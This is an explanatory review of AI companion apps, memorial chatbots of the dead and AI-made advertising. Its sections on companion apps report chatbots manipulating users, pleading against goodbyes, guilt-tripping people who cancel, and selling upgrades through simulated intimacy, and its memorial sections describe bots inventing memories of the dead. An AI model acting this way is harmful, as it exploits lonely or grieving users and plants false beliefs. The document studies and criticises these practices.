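De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour came from developers' instructions or from training. A model could also have learned it from fiction and ordinary conversation, where people often protest when someone leaves. The replies appeared after only four exchanges, so they don't depend on a long relationship, but any of these causes could still explain them.

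Flourish shows that a companion app doesn't have to try to stop people leaving. It is weak evidence about why the other apps did, since it differs from them in purpose, business model and probably instructions, and it has no marketplace of characters.

The mix of tactics also suggests that in 2025 nobody had tuned these goodbyes very carefully for time in the app. If companies had tested different goodbyes and kept whichever held people longest, curiosity hooks should have dominated. They made up only 16% of the manipulative replies, far less than pleas of neglect, which performed worst. This evidence is modest, because a company might care more about whether users return the next day, and long-term users may respond differently from paid participants who are new to the companion.

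### A wider catalogue of dark patterns

A dark pattern is a design that impairs users' choices to steer them towards what serves the provider. Designers first used the term for websites, where a typical example is confirm-shaming, such as making customers click "No, I like paying full price" to decline a discount. *DarkBench* (2025), a test of dark patterns in language models, left out confirm-shaming on the grounds that chatbots rarely used that kind of emotional manipulation. The audit of companion apps suggests that this was a serious omission, though it examined different products.

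Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026), in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, do include it. They collected dark patterns that researchers had already described in websites, games and other technologies, and asked which could occur in a chatbot. The result is a list of 37, in five groups:

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Data and memory exploitation | Promising that a secret is safe when the company can read it |
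| Misleading information | Claiming that the chatbot never makes things up |
| Compromised autonomy | Rewarding users for logging in every day |
| False social and emotional connection | Implying that a user who leaves is neglecting the chatbot |
| Coercive monetisation | Sending a blurred picture that only subscribers can open |

The list describes possible patterns but doesn't measure how common each one is. It is also broad enough to include hallucinations, the confident errors that language models make, even though most companies want to eliminate them. Joshi and colleagues justify this by focusing on the effect on the user, regardless of what the designer intended. They add that differences between platforms show how much design still matters, even when the model generates a particular sentence.

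They object to some items on the list only in certain circumstances. A daily reward or a chatbot that pretends to have watched a film may be what a user wants, but becomes objectionable when the company uses the resulting closeness to sell her something. They would rule out three patterns entirely: exploiting users' emotions, targeting them when they are vulnerable, and getting them to make purchases without noticing.

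Some of their examples come from general-purpose assistants, including two from ChatGPT that an audit of goodbyes alone would miss. ChatGPT has ended answers with teasers such as "If you want, I'll tell you what it is", which are similar to the curiosity hook that worked best in the experiment. It also suggested breaks to people who had been chatting for a long time, but the pop-up showed "keep chatting" as a large black button and the way out as small text reading "This was helpful".

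### Selling to someone who feels close

Rauh and colleagues looked for sales tactics in five popular companion apps (Replika, Nomi, Paradot, HiWaifu and Linky) by using them as a new customer would. In November 2025, one researcher followed a script through each app, first without paying and then with a subscription, and recorded the screen. Other team members annotated the recordings and logged 276 instances of dark patterns. The dominant theme was the companies' efforts to make money.

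Many of the apps' tactics were ordinary tricks, such as a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny cross. Others relied on the user's relationship with the companion. Paradot told the user that her companion was forming memories of their conversations, then showed her an offer to upgrade when she tried to read them. Replika displayed the companion behind its subscription screens and had it respond warmly when the user bought things for it. Replika, Paradot and Linky all assigned the relationship a level, and reaching a higher level could unlock more "intimacy".

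The researchers also told each companion that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's reply included "Wait, please don't go! I value our friendship and would miss you deeply". Replika's included "what's making you want to cancel our chats?" and Linky's included "Why would you do that?" HiWaifu's character made a mildly guilt-inducing remark but walked away, and Paradot produced only a picture of the companion with a blank expression. The test used one message per app, so it can't show how often such replies occur. But it extends the audit's finding from leaving a conversation to cancelling a subscription, where giving in means continuing to pay, not just staying another minute or two.

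Annotators looking for dark patterns could not agree on whether a character's thanks after a purchase was manipulative, or whether some advertisements were just marketing. Their disagreement rate was 12% for patterns that didn't fit existing definitions, about twice the overall rate.

Joshi and colleagues cite a complaint against Replika that gives a clearer case. The companion sent a user blurred "romantic selfies" as though he could view them. When he found that he couldn't, it replied, "No worries! Maybe someday we'll upgrade to the pro version together". The selfie makes the user curious, as it does after a goodbye, but here he has to pay to see it. The word "together" also presents a payment to the company as something the couple would do for each other.

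*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) mentions another companion app where users formed romantic attachments and the chatbot sometimes sold them services or collected their personal data. Such cases show companies selling to users through their relationship with a chatbot, but not waiting until a particular user was sad or lonely to make an offer. The experiments on sadness and spending suggest that this timing would be the most worrying tactic. Joshi and colleagues list it as a possibility but say there is no evidence that companies use it. Finding out would require records of what many users confided and when each offer appeared, which the companies hold.

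## Do memorial chatbots comfort mourners or harm them?

Unlike a new Replika companion, a memorial chatbot has to imitate someone its user may have known for decades. Because that person is dead, no one can say for certain what they really thought.

### How the imitation works

To make the simplest kind of memorial chatbot, a mourner gives a general-purpose chatbot a paragraph describing the dead person's character and way of talking, and asks it to answer as that person. The description becomes part of the prompt, the text that the model processes before producing each reply. One of Li and Lan's interviewees wrote out how she and her late boyfriend had met and fallen in love. Another supplied a friend's favourite phrases.

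Other systems use much more material. Spitale and Germani list emails, text messages, social media posts, photographs, videos and voice recordings. Software can search old messages for passages relevant to the user's question and add them to the prompt. A developer can also train the model further on the messages, which makes its wording more like the dead person's. A separate program can then read the replies aloud in a copy of the person's voice.

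The material a mourner supplies, however extensive, covers only a fraction of a life. A language model produces likely next words, and it learned what is likely mostly from other people's writing. If a user asks a bot imitating their grandmother about an afternoon that no message mentions, the model will usually answer anyway, with something a grandmother might plausibly have said. MIT Media Lab's *Can digital ghosts help us heal* describes a bot that imitated an old man born in an Algiers slum in 1927. It produced the phrase "the Parkinson's that plagued my later years", which sounds more like a newspaper than like him. Morris and Brubaker (2025) define "generative ghosts" as producing new content, not just repeating what someone left behind.

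A company can mostly avoid inventing words for the dead by playing back only what they recorded. StoryFile, for example, sells interactive versions of filmed interviews. Tikvah's *I shall go to him* (2026) recounts how Peter Listro, who was 83 and dying of blood cancer, recorded stock phrases for StoryFile, including "I love you too" and "bye for now". An avatar could still play his "I love you too" in answer to a remark he never heard. *Synthetic afterlives* (Kidd and Nieto McAvoy, 2025) describes a related tension on such platforms between archiving someone's past and continually reanimating it.

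### Twenty minutes with a grandparent

*Designing Conversations with the Dead* (Manning, Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), a University of Colorado Boulder study, tested two chatbots with 16 people aged 22 to 50 who had lost a relative or friend. Participants described the dead person's personality and way of communicating, then texted with both bots in random order, for about 20 minutes each. One bot wrote as the dead person, while the other wrote about them in the third person, like a family archivist. Behind the scenes, a researcher pasted each message into ChatGPT, checked the answer and sometimes edited it lightly, so replies took 60 to 90 seconds.

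Most participants found the first-person bot more compelling. One woman said it gave her "the closure I needed so bad". Another, whose grandmother had once promised to visit her after dying, thanked the bot for keeping the promise and asked it to come again. According to CU Boulder's *If you could chat with an AI ghost*, participants preferred this bot "across the board", but the paper describes exceptions. One woman preferred the third-person bot because the first-person one was "almost too real". Another thought the third-person bot was more like her grandmother, who had always talked at her rather than with her.

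Whether the bot referred to the dead person as "I" or "she" made less difference than the researchers expected. Several people began calling the third-person bot "grandma" or "grandpa" as soon as it introduced itself, and nobody made the opposite mistake. Third-person wording therefore looks like a weak safeguard against treating a simulation as the person.

All the participants said they would use the technology again, according to CU Boulder, yet almost all feared what it might do to grieving relatives. One worried that her brother, who was still asking "How could she do this to me?" months after a death, could become addicted to looking for an answer. People often believe others are more easily influenced than they are, which could explain some of this concern. But the participants may also have been right, since people most overwhelmed by a death are unlikely to volunteer for such a study.

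Most of the 16 participants had lost a grandparent, only two had lost someone within the past year, and none had lost a spouse or child. A researcher was on camera throughout. The study shows that a short, supervised conversation can comfort people like these, but it can't show what happens to a new widow who uses a bot alone every night. Manning, who lost his sister when they were children, imagined his 11-year-old self talking to a simulation of her late at night without supervision and called it "a very scary thought".

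### The wrong word and the wrong fact

Manning and colleagues found that participants cared more about whether a reply sounded like the dead person than about whether it was accurate. The illusion ended for one man when his stepfather's bot called him "champ", although it had the stepfather's background right. A woman was put off by Spanish endearments her grandmother would never have used. One participant was moved by the question "Are you taking care of your heart, not just everyone else's?", which contains no facts about the dead person.

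This helps explain how a bot can be both comforting and wrong. A model can often imitate someone's tone from a short description, and a mourner can tell immediately whether it sounds right, but she may have no way to check the facts. Participants often asked about things they had forgotten or never known, and an invented answer can feel true if the voice is right. A more capable model might avoid "champ" without having any more information about the stepfather's life, which would make its inventions harder to notice.

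A memorial chatbot can comfort a mourner without making her believe anything false. One of Li and Lan's interviewees felt guilty because she had once thought her suffering grandmother might be better off dead. Talking to the bot felt like being forgiven, though she said she knew it wasn't real. But if a son asks a bot whether his father was proud of him and takes the answer as information about his father, his comfort depends on believing something that could be false.

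### Months with a memorial chatbot

Li and Lan's interviewees had used their bots for between one month and two years, and most reported emotional relief. One told a friend about her grandfather's death, but the friend replied that what was done was done and she had to move forward. With a bot, she could bring up the subject as often as she wanted. Another interviewee compared her bot to a crutch that could support her for a moment.

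Much of the bots' resemblance to the dead came from the users themselves. One user left out anything about her grandmother that she considered a family shame. A man explained his bot's memory lapses by telling himself that his uncle had been old and naturally forgot things. A woman whose father had been stern and stubborn said she would "gradually forget" those traits because she didn't want him to be like that. Mourners have always idealised the dead, as most eulogies show, but a bot built from flattering memories keeps repeating them, which could make that version of the person the most familiar one.

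Mistakes could also protect users. An illogical answer sometimes reminded them that they were talking to software and led them to step back. One man kept his distance from the bot modeled on his friend because he was afraid of becoming attached and getting hurt again. If better models make fewer obvious mistakes, users will get fewer of these reminders.

The interviews probably make memorial chatbots look better than they are. Li and Lan recruited people from online communities that discuss digital mourning, and their one-month minimum excluded anyone who found a bot horrible and deleted it the next day. Twenty of the 26 participants were under 30, and again none had lost a spouse or child.

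Character.AI users disagree more openly. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* found 235 Reddit posts about bots of dead people or pets, roughly 1% of those it analysed. One user had recreated a late girlfriend and felt numb, but took comfort in pretending she was still there. Another warned that the bot's slightly different personality could overshadow memories of the real woman, so that the user would lose her twice. A third was disgusted that anyone would make a bot of a dead child. The count of 235 covers posts rather than users, and it is rough because an AI model did the sorting and agreed only moderately with the researchers about which posts described emotional outcomes.

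### Who would want one?

Most bereaved people seem reluctant to use a memorial chatbot. Moriuchi, Hollebeek and colleagues (2026), in *The digital afterlife*, showed 197 bereaved Americans, and later another 200, a two-minute video of a mother using a virtual reality headset and gloves to meet a simulation of her dead seven-year-old daughter. Average willingness to use such technology was 3.16 out of 7 in the first group and 2.82 in the second, both below the midpoint of 4. A text chat with a simulated grandfather might have put fewer people off, but Beauchemin (2026), in *AI ghosts are a ‘tool of our age’*, reports a survey in which most Canadians said they would not turn to memorial chatbots after losing a partner.

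Moriuchi and colleagues mainly wanted to know what makes some mourners more receptive. Willingness was higher among people who liked the technology and those who felt a stronger continuing bond with the dead person. The link between liking it and willingness was stronger among people who considered it ethically acceptable, though accounting for this difference explained less than two additional percentage points of the variation. Everyone answered all the questions in one sitting, so the results don't show that any of these attitudes caused the others.

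The researchers also report a window of seven to eight years after a death, during which mourners with strong bonds are most receptive. This figure is weakly supported, though a company might be tempted to plan its marketing around it. It comes from the first study alone, and everyone in the second had been bereaved for about four years or less. The analysis also describes people with above-average scores for time since the loss as the more recently bereaved, which makes sense only if the researchers reversed the scale.

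### Could a chatbot change what people remember?

One of Li and Lan's interviewees, a 29-year-old woman, showed an old photograph to a bot that played her grandmother. The bot replied that it had been windy that day, and that the woman had refused to wear her scarf and wrapped it around her grandmother's neck instead. The woman couldn't remember this. She wondered whether she had forgotten it or the bot had made it up, and she could no longer ask her grandmother.

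Helena Ward, a philosopher at Oxford, warns of "mnemonic distortion" in a paper published in *Philosophy & Technology* in November 2026. As SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) explains her argument, a bot misrepresents the dead person, the user absorbs the error, and some of the user's later memories of that person come from the software. Ward thinks this can result in "reshaping or, at worst, replacing our memories".

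The problem begins with what Ward calls boundary conflation. A bot may repeat something a woman wrote, guess at her opinion, or invent an event, all in the same voice and without marking which is which. Ward compares this to reading a biography of an author one knows well. The familiar parts are correct, so the reader also trusts the unfamiliar parts, even those the biographer made up. Ward adds that people tend to overestimate the accuracy of language models and to think a source that responds is more capable than one that doesn't. Grief can also impair mourners' thinking.

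Some users say they want only a feeling of closeness, not information. Ward replies that they can still be misled, because someone who asks a simulated father about today's news will come away with a belief about what he would have thought. A daughter who imagines her father's opinion could also be wrong, and Ward accepts that human memory is unreliable. But Ward argues that the chatbot is different because its user didn't create the error and can't easily check it.

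That distinction is hard to draw in Li and Lan's interviews, because users supplied and corrected much of what their bots produced. The woman who was forgetting her father's sternness had chosen to forget it. Ward's argument applies better to the scarf, which the user had neither described nor asked for.

There is little direct evidence that memorial chatbots create false memories. The woman with the photograph was unsure about the scarf, but she didn't come to believe in it. The closest experiment is in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024). Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues simulated interviews with witnesses to a crime, using suggestive questions, and compared a generative chatbot with a scripted one, a survey and a control condition. They found that a chatbot can make misleading questions more likely to create false memories, but memorial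 chatbots aren't usually designed to mislead. Mourners also know far more about the person they lost than witnesses know about a crime. That could make their memories harder to change, although longing might make them more willing to accept a new one.

A bot might also weaken a mourner's ability to imagine the dead person for herself. The Common Reader's *My Mother the Griefbot* describes a woman who could no longer talk to her father in her head after using a "Dadbot". This is a single anecdote, but if many users had the same experience, memorial chatbots would damage the inner relationship with the dead that their defenders want them to support.

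Ward argues that the risk depends on design. Spitale and Germani mention the option of limiting avatars to the person's recorded words, which would prevent most made-up statements. A less restrictive bot could label which statements came from the record and which the model generated. These labels would be more informative than third-person wording, but they would interrupt the conversation users came for, and some users would probably turn the labels off.

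### Continuing bonds or prolonged grief?

The hopeful clinical view is that a memorial chatbot gives mourners another way to continue a bond and say what they left unsaid. Therapists already use a similar method in psychiatrist Katherine Shear's treatment for prolonged grief, where patients hold an imagined conversation with the dead person and speak both parts. Spitale and Germani cite a suggestion that a bot could similarly ease the pain "in small batches". Eugenia Kuyda said her bot of Roman Mazurenko was about accepting his death, not pretending he was alive. The comparison with therapy is limited, however, because Shear's patients supply the replies themselves and have a therapist with them.

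The opposing fear is that a bot could make a death harder to accept. Attachment theory predicts that newly bereaved people will try to get close to the person they have lost. Over time, most maintain the bond through memories and values instead. A bot that always answers could keep rewarding the search for contact. Spitale and Germani describe critics' concern that users might become dependent and "locked" in mourning. A widow who spends every evening with a simulation of her husband may also be avoiding the fact that he is dead, even though she seems to think about him constantly.

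These views are compatible if the effect depends on how someone uses the bot. In 1999, Margaret Stroebe and Henk Schut proposed that mourners cope by moving back and forth between confronting the loss and getting on with life. A weekly conversation might help someone confront a loss she otherwise avoids, while several hours every night could leave little time for anything else. Li and Lan suggest watching for signs that a mourner has trouble disengaging from the bot, depends on it emotionally, or persistently avoids the reality of the loss. Children may need stricter limits, because a young child who can still video-chat with her dead mother may struggle to understand that death is permanent.

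Nora Freya Lindemann argued in 2022 that memorial chatbots could disrupt ordinary grieving but might help people whose grief is severe or prolonged. She would treat them as medical devices and require evidence that they are safe and effective before they are widely used. That evidence is missing. Neither Manning and colleagues nor Li and Lan cite a controlled or long-term study of how memorial chatbots affect the course of grief, and neither team measured symptoms of prolonged grief. Li and Lan call the long-term clinical effects unclear.

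Users' reports can't fill this gap, because grief usually eases anyway. Someone who feels better after a year with a bot might have improved as much, or sooner, without it. Researchers could randomly assign willing mourners to use a bot or write letters to the dead person, then track their symptoms beyond the first anniversary of the death. To test Ward's argument, they could ask everyone to record their memories at the start and later check whether any new memories match things the bot made up. They would also have to decide what to do with the bots when the study ended, since taking one away could feel like another bereavement.

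## Can simulations of the dead be used to sell or persuade?

A memorial chatbot that comforts a mourner in her grandmother's voice could also use that voice to sell her something. The best-known example is fictional and comes from *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars*, in which Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska (2024) invented three products, with customers and slogans, to work out what could go wrong when companies simulate the dead.

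### Three invented products

MaNana is an app that simulates dead grandmothers. It costs fifty euros a month, or is free for users who accept occasional advertisements in the bot's messages and speech. Bianca, whose grandmother Laura died seven years ago, can't afford the subscription and uses the free version. The bot reproduces Laura's accent and even her typing errors. One evening, while Bianca is cooking carbonara from Laura's recipe, the bot advises her to order a portion from a delivery service, which Laura would never have suggested. Bianca feels that she has disrespected her grandmother's memory, and finds that she can delete her own account but not the bot.

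Paren't is for bereaved children. A dying mother trains a bot of herself for her eight-year-old son, and when he later speaks of her in the past tense, it corrects him. A man in palliative care secretly uses Stay to build a simulation of himself and names his two adult children as its users. His son ignores the invitation and gets a barrage of reminders. His daughter finds the conversations comforting at first and then exhausting, but the company won't switch the bot off because her father paid for twenty years in advance.

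Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska considered all three products technically and legally possible in 2024, which doesn't mean they are likely. Bianca's disgust is a guess about how a customer would react.

They make four main recommendations to companies. The first is mutual consent, meaning that both the person whose data goes into the bot and the person meant to talk to it should agree. Only adults should have access. Companies should make clear that the bot is software and explain the risks before anyone starts, much as broadcasters warn people with epilepsy about flashing images. Companies should also have a respectful way to retire a bot, on request or after long disuse.

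MaNana would break only some of these rules. Bianca is an adult who agreed to the advertisements, but Laura never consented and nobody can retire her bot. A company could fix both problems and still have a simulated grandmother recommend takeaway food. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska treat such advertising as a threat to the dead person's dignity, but none of their recommendations prohibits it.

### What memorial companies sell

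In August 2025, NPR's *AI 'deadbots' are persuasive* asked companies whether they would use avatars of the dead in advertising. Alex Quinn, who runs StoryFile's parent company, rejected scripted endorsements: "Why the hell would I want my grandma to say anything that's not authentic?" But he was "absolutely interested" in other ways to earn advertising money, such as interrupting conversations with commercial breaks or having the avatar ask users about their tastes, such as their favourite athlete or which jerseys they might like.

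The commercial break is easier to defend than the questions, because the user can see that it is an advertisement and that her grandmother isn't delivering it. It would still reach her just after a conversation that may have made her sad, and so perhaps more willing to pay. A living grandmother who asks which jersey someone likes is probably planning a birthday present. If her simulation asks on behalf of advertisers, the user may answer without realising that the answer is for them, and the question is also inauthentic by Quinn's own standard.

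The companies' more visible changes since then have had little to do with advertising. HereAfter, which played back people's own recorded stories, charged up to $7.99 a month or $199.99 once. In July 2026 the trade outlet Obitley reported that it was closing. In a notice on its website, *It's time for us to say goodbye*, HereAfter tells customers to send an email if they want their recordings. StoryFile sought bankruptcy protection in 2024 but still operates. Eternos, another company that preserved people's voices for their families, raised $10.3 million in November 2025 under a new name, Uare.ai. It now markets mainly to living professionals who want to sell their expertise through an AI copy of themselves.

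字母榜's *用AI“复活”家人，似乎不是个好生意* ("Using AI to 'revive' family doesn't seem to be a good business", 2026), a Chinese review of the industry, suggests that grief alone may not support an AI start-up. It describes subscriptions, one-off fees and corporate work, but no memorial company that sells advertisements. *AI Chatbots Let People Keep Dead Loved Ones Alive. Should They?* reports that You, Only Virtual, one of the better-known firms, has only thousands of users. *Conversing With the Departed* reports that the Chinese firm Super Brain charged at least $1,400 for a basic avatar in December 2023 and later halved its price.

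Weak sales could make advertising through simulations of the dead either less or more likely. Advertisers have little reason to target a few thousand mourners, but a company that is running out of money has more reason to try something it once found distasteful.

Many people recreate their dead on general-purpose chatbots or companion apps, so advertisements may also reach mourners without any memorial company choosing to run them. Someone who simulates her grandmother on an app that carries advertisements will see them alongside the simulation's messages. Meta, which earns most of its money from advertising, has patented a way to simulate a dead person's activity on social media, though it said it had no plans to use the method.

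For now, simulated relatives mostly help sell subscriptions to the services that provide them. Even so, they don't always press users to stay when they say goodbye, as companion apps can. Anthony, a 55-year-old lab technician, paid $30 to recreate his late cousin on the companion platform Botify. Almost two years after the death, he told the bot that he might slowly let his cousin go. It replied that there might be "a kernel of wisdom" in that.

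### A dead man's statement in court

The most consequential use of a simulated dead person so far was at a criminal sentencing, not in selling a product. In November 2021, Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road-rage confrontation in Arizona. Before the sentencing in May 2025, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, struggled to decide what to tell the judge, so she instead wrote a script for her brother, whom she knew to be forgiving. Her husband and a friend used AI to turn it into a video with his face and voice. Ten people spoke in support of Pelkey, and the video came last, according to NPR's *After an Arizona man was shot*.

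The figure in the video first said it was an AI recreation of Pelkey, then told Horcasitas, "I believe in forgiveness and in God who forgives." It also called the video "a true representation" of who he had been, unlike how he was portrayed in court. Judge Todd Lang said he felt the forgiveness was genuine. He sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years, one year more than prosecutors had recommended, according to TheBlaze.

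Horcasitas appealed. The state and the family argued that the video was clearly credited to Wales and was no different from any other video shown at a sentencing, according to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026). Arizona lets victims make their statements in any digital format. But on 30 September 2026 the state's Court of Appeals upheld the conviction and threw out the sentence, ruling that Lang had relied on an unreliable video (Bot Mutiny, *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence*, 2026). Gault's *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (2026) quotes the court's finding that the video carried "undue emotional weight". Wales responded that "Chris' sentiment does not change".

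The ruling is good evidence that a simulated dead person can influence an important decision, but we can't tell from it how large the influence was. Lang had also heard from ten living people and might have passed the same sentence without the video. Oddly, the video expressed forgiveness, yet the sentence was longer than the prosecutors wanted. Perhaps the video made Pelkey seem a greater loss, which moved the judge toward a harsher sentence despite its forgiving words.

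Because of the opening disclosure, nobody in the room could have mistaken the video for a recording of Pelkey, but it still moved Judge Lang. If Wales had read the same script aloud as her own view of her brother, Lang could have weighed it as a sister's opinion. Coming from Pelkey's face, it looked more like his own testimony, though he was dead and couldn't testify.

### Campaigns and advertisements

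Joaquin Oliver was 17 when a gunman killed him at his school in Parkland, Florida, in 2018. His parents have used simulations of him to campaign against gun violence since 2020, when a computer-generated Joaquin asked Americans to vote. In 2024 a campaign called The Shotline let people send members of Congress messages in the AI-generated voices of six people killed by guns, including Joaquin. In August 2025 the journalist Jim Acosta published an interview with a new avatar of Joaquin, which caused a backlash online, according to Freethink's *AI deadbots can keep “you” around after death*. His father, Manuel, told NPR that it was "just another advocacy tool".

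A member of Congress who hears Joaquin's voice never knew him, so the voice can't draw on an old relationship, as a simulated grandmother's could. Its influence comes instead from his being a victim, and many people would find it cruel to argue with a murdered teenager. Manuel Oliver presumably believes the urgency he wants to create fits the facts, so on Noggle's account he isn't manipulating anyone. But an interview encourages viewers to think they are learning Joaquin's opinions. He might have held different ones at 25, and Acosta could not find that out by questioning a simulation.

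Advertisers have used dead performers for decades. A 1997 Dirt Devil commercial digitally altered footage of Fred Astaire, who had died ten years earlier, to show him dancing with a vacuum cleaner. AI can now create performances that no camera recorded. For its 70th anniversary in 2023, Volkswagen Brazil released a film in which the singer Elis Regina drives an old Volkswagen van and sings a duet with her daughter, Maria Rita, who was four when Regina died in 1982. The film combines grief and nostalgia with a product launch, since Maria Rita drives the new electric version of the van.

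The film moved many viewers. Others objected because Regina had criticised Brazil's military dictatorship, and Volkswagen's Brazilian company had cooperated with it. CONAR, the advertising industry's self-regulatory body, dismissed complaints about the film that August. Its ethics council reasoned that Regina's heirs had consented and that the film showed her doing something she did in life. A majority also rejected the complaint that Volkswagen should have disclosed its use of AI, because no specific rule required disclosure and the technique was obvious.

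CONAR's second reason would have protected Laura from being made to recommend takeaways, since she never did so when she was alive. It protects Regina less well, because although she did sing, singing in a Volkswagen advertisement also endorses Volkswagen, which she had not done in life.

### Why a dead relative is an unusual messenger

Even good evidence about dead celebrities would only partly answer the question for mourners, because Regina's fans never had a private relationship with her. Neither Manning's experiment nor Li and Lan's interviews, two of the main studies of memorial chatbots, measured whether a simulated relative's recommendation led people to buy something or change their opinions. The expectation that such recommendations would be powerful therefore rests on argument rather than results.

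One reason is that Laura, not the company that sold the advertisement, earned Bianca's trust. What people know about a persuader normally helps to protect them, but Bianca knows that Laura loved her and had no interest in selling her dinner. That is true of Laura but irrelevant to judging the company, so the better Bianca knew her grandmother, the more misleading her knowledge becomes.

Knowing that a memorial chatbot is software may not stop it from influencing people. Melissa Lunardini, who trains grief counsellors to understand these tools, worries about "alief deception", in which people know the truth but are still taken in emotionally. By contrast, criminals who clone a living relative's voice to demand a ransom need the victim to believe the voice is real.

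The dead also can't object. When a fake Tom Hanks promoted a dental plan in 2023, the real one warned his followers that he had nothing to do with it. After a death, only other people who knew the person can make that correction. They can do so for a public advertisement, as Regina's critics did, but nobody else reads what a simulated grandmother writes to Bianca. The user has to notice any invention herself, and Li and Lan's interviewee with the photograph couldn't tell whether her bot had made up the scarf.

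A simulated dead parent might also be harder to refuse than a salesperson. Saying no to a simulated mother could feel like disappointing her again, especially for someone who already feels guilty about how they treated her. This is the least certain part of the argument. Guilt had no detectable effect when De Freitas and colleagues had a chatbot plead with people who had just met it, and nobody has run that experiment with a dead parent's voice.

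Such advertisements may also fail because the illusion can break easily. Manning's participants lost it over a single wrong word, and Bianca lost it over a takeaway. Kidd and Nieto McAvoy tried four memorial services using their own messages and recordings, and got repetitive answers, a voice that one listener called "too posh", and a cheerful, emoji-filled conversation about a death by drowning. Those tests were in 2024, and better models should make fewer such mistakes. But even a perfect imitation would seem false if it praised something the dead person disliked.

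A sensible advertiser would therefore keep the bot in character. If Laura always bought one brand of pasta, the manufacturer could pay for her bot to mention it while Bianca cooked. Bianca would probably enjoy the memory. She would have no way to tell that the mention was paid for, which would make this advertisement both more effective and more manipulative than the one for the takeaway.

### Whose consent counts?

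Families often disagree about whether to simulate someone. When Eugenia Kuyda made her bot of Roman Mazurenko, four friends told her they were uneasy and refused to talk to it, while his mother found comfort in it and defended the project. Carl Öhman and Luciano Floridi compare a person's data to a corpse, which others should not use merely for profit. They would forbid companies to recreate a dead friend or relative who had not consented. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska share the aim but think a ban is unworkable, because a company can't easily check what someone wanted. They would have the app ask users questions such as whether they had ever discussed how the person wished to be remembered. That might make a thoughtful user stop, but a company that earns money from each new bot has little reason to encourage such doubts.

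Relatives usually know best what the dead person would have wanted, but they may also have a stake in the answer. Heirs can profit from an advertisement, and Wales and Manuel Oliver each wanted to make an audience feel something. A relative's consent is more convincing when the simulation repeats what the person demonstrably said than when it takes a position on something new.

A few people decide before they die how their image can be used. The actor Robin Williams, who died in 2014, restricted the commercial use of his image for 25 years after his death. Most people leave no such instructions, and even clear consent covers only the uses they had in mind. When Peter Listro recorded "I love you too" for StoryFile, he presumably meant it for his family, not for the company's sponsors to use.

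Consent from the dead and their families does not protect the listener. Suppose a man agreed before his death that his avatar would recommend an insurer to his grandchildren, and the whole family approved. The company would not have wronged him, but it would still be using the grandchildren's trust in him to sell them insurance. The mutual consent that Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska propose is better because it lets the grandchildren refuse to talk to the avatar. It helps them less once they have started, because they may have agreed to hear from their grandfather without agreeing to judge an advertisement in his voice when they are upset.

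The best argument for allowing such advertisements is that they pay for the service. Bianca took the free version because she couldn't afford fifty euros a month, and a ban might leave people like her without access. But a company could show her the same advertisements between conversations, in a voice that wasn't Laura's. The company would probably earn less that way, by roughly the amount Laura's voice was worth to the advertiser.

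## Do AI-made advertisements and AI influencers move people?

Most AI-made advertisements use images such as a snowy street, a smiling stranger or a hungry child rather than imitating someone the viewer has lost, and they only need to evoke a brief feeling. Because generated variants cost little to make, a company can try dozens of pictures and keep the one that works. It can also generate footage of a past that was never filmed, build an advertisement around one customer's photographs, or use a friendly face that belongs to no real person.

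### Cheap variants and real clicks

INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026) describes a live Instagram campaign in which Remi Daviet and Yohei Nishimura tested AI-generated image variants for an outdoor-activities company. Their system generated background images, learned which ones drew clicks, and followed the brand's visual rules. People clicked on 0.98% of its advertisements and 0.65% of a professional designer's. AI images chosen only for their looks got 0.78%, so much of the gain came from searching through variants. Eighteen months later, without retraining, the same system had a much smaller lead over the company's newer human-designed campaign, 3.38% to 3.24%.

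*AI in disguise* (Exner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) used data from Taboola, a company that places advertisements on news sites, to compare 4,633 advertisements in campaigns where the same advertiser had launched AI-generated and human-made images on the same day. Nobody told viewers which images were AI-generated. On average the two kinds did equally well. AI images beat human-made ones only when they didn't look like AI. Observers judged more than 45% of the AI images to be definitely or probably human-made, and large faces helped AI images pass as human-made.

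Taboola commissioned the study, according to AdNews' *Study* (2026), and launched its own image generator during the period the data cover. Equal performance is a good result for a company offering a much cheaper way to make advertisements. The most commonly advertised products were technology and personal finance, so the clicks are weak evidence about nostalgia or grief.

### Coca-Cola's Christmas trucks

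Coca-Cola's "Holidays Are Coming" advertisement dates from 1995 and shows illuminated red trucks driving through the snow. The company released an AI-generated remake in 2024 and another in 2025, in which sloths and other animals watch the trucks go by. For the second, a small team refined more than 70,000 video clips in a month, according to Creative Moment's *Coca-Cola’s effort looks decent, but are the AI grinches silenced?*. Much of the nostalgia is for the advertisement itself, which many viewers treat as the start of Christmas. Viewers won't mistake the 2025 film's cartoon animals for their own childhood memories, so it invents little that they might believe.

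Many people hated both versions of Coca-Cola's AI-generated Christmas ad. MediaPost quotes a leading comment that called the 2024 film "the most soulless commercial possible", and VnExpress' *Coca-Cola slammed again for ‘soulless’ AI-generated Christmas ad* reports calls for a boycott in 2025. Yet The Grocer reports that each film scored 5.9 stars, the test's highest rating, when the research company System1 showed them to panels of viewers. The 2024 viewers didn't know that AI had made the film. System1's *AI or No AI, Coke Gets the Christmas Love* reports that a few viewers of the 2025 version criticised the AI but that the vast majority enjoyed the animals and the trucks.

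System1 does not name a client who commissioned the 2025 test. It sells such tests and published the result beside an invitation to buy one, so it had a commercial reason to say something surprising about the season's most talked-about advertisement, though that doesn't make the scores wrong.

A more basic limit of the scores is that System1 didn't compare the remakes with a new film made without AI. Viewers of the 2025 remake were happiest during a shot of the trucks, which Coca-Cola had been using for thirty years. Since both remakes reached the top of the scale, a better version couldn't have scored higher. The results suggest that AI production didn't spoil a much-loved advertisement for people who weren't thinking about AI.

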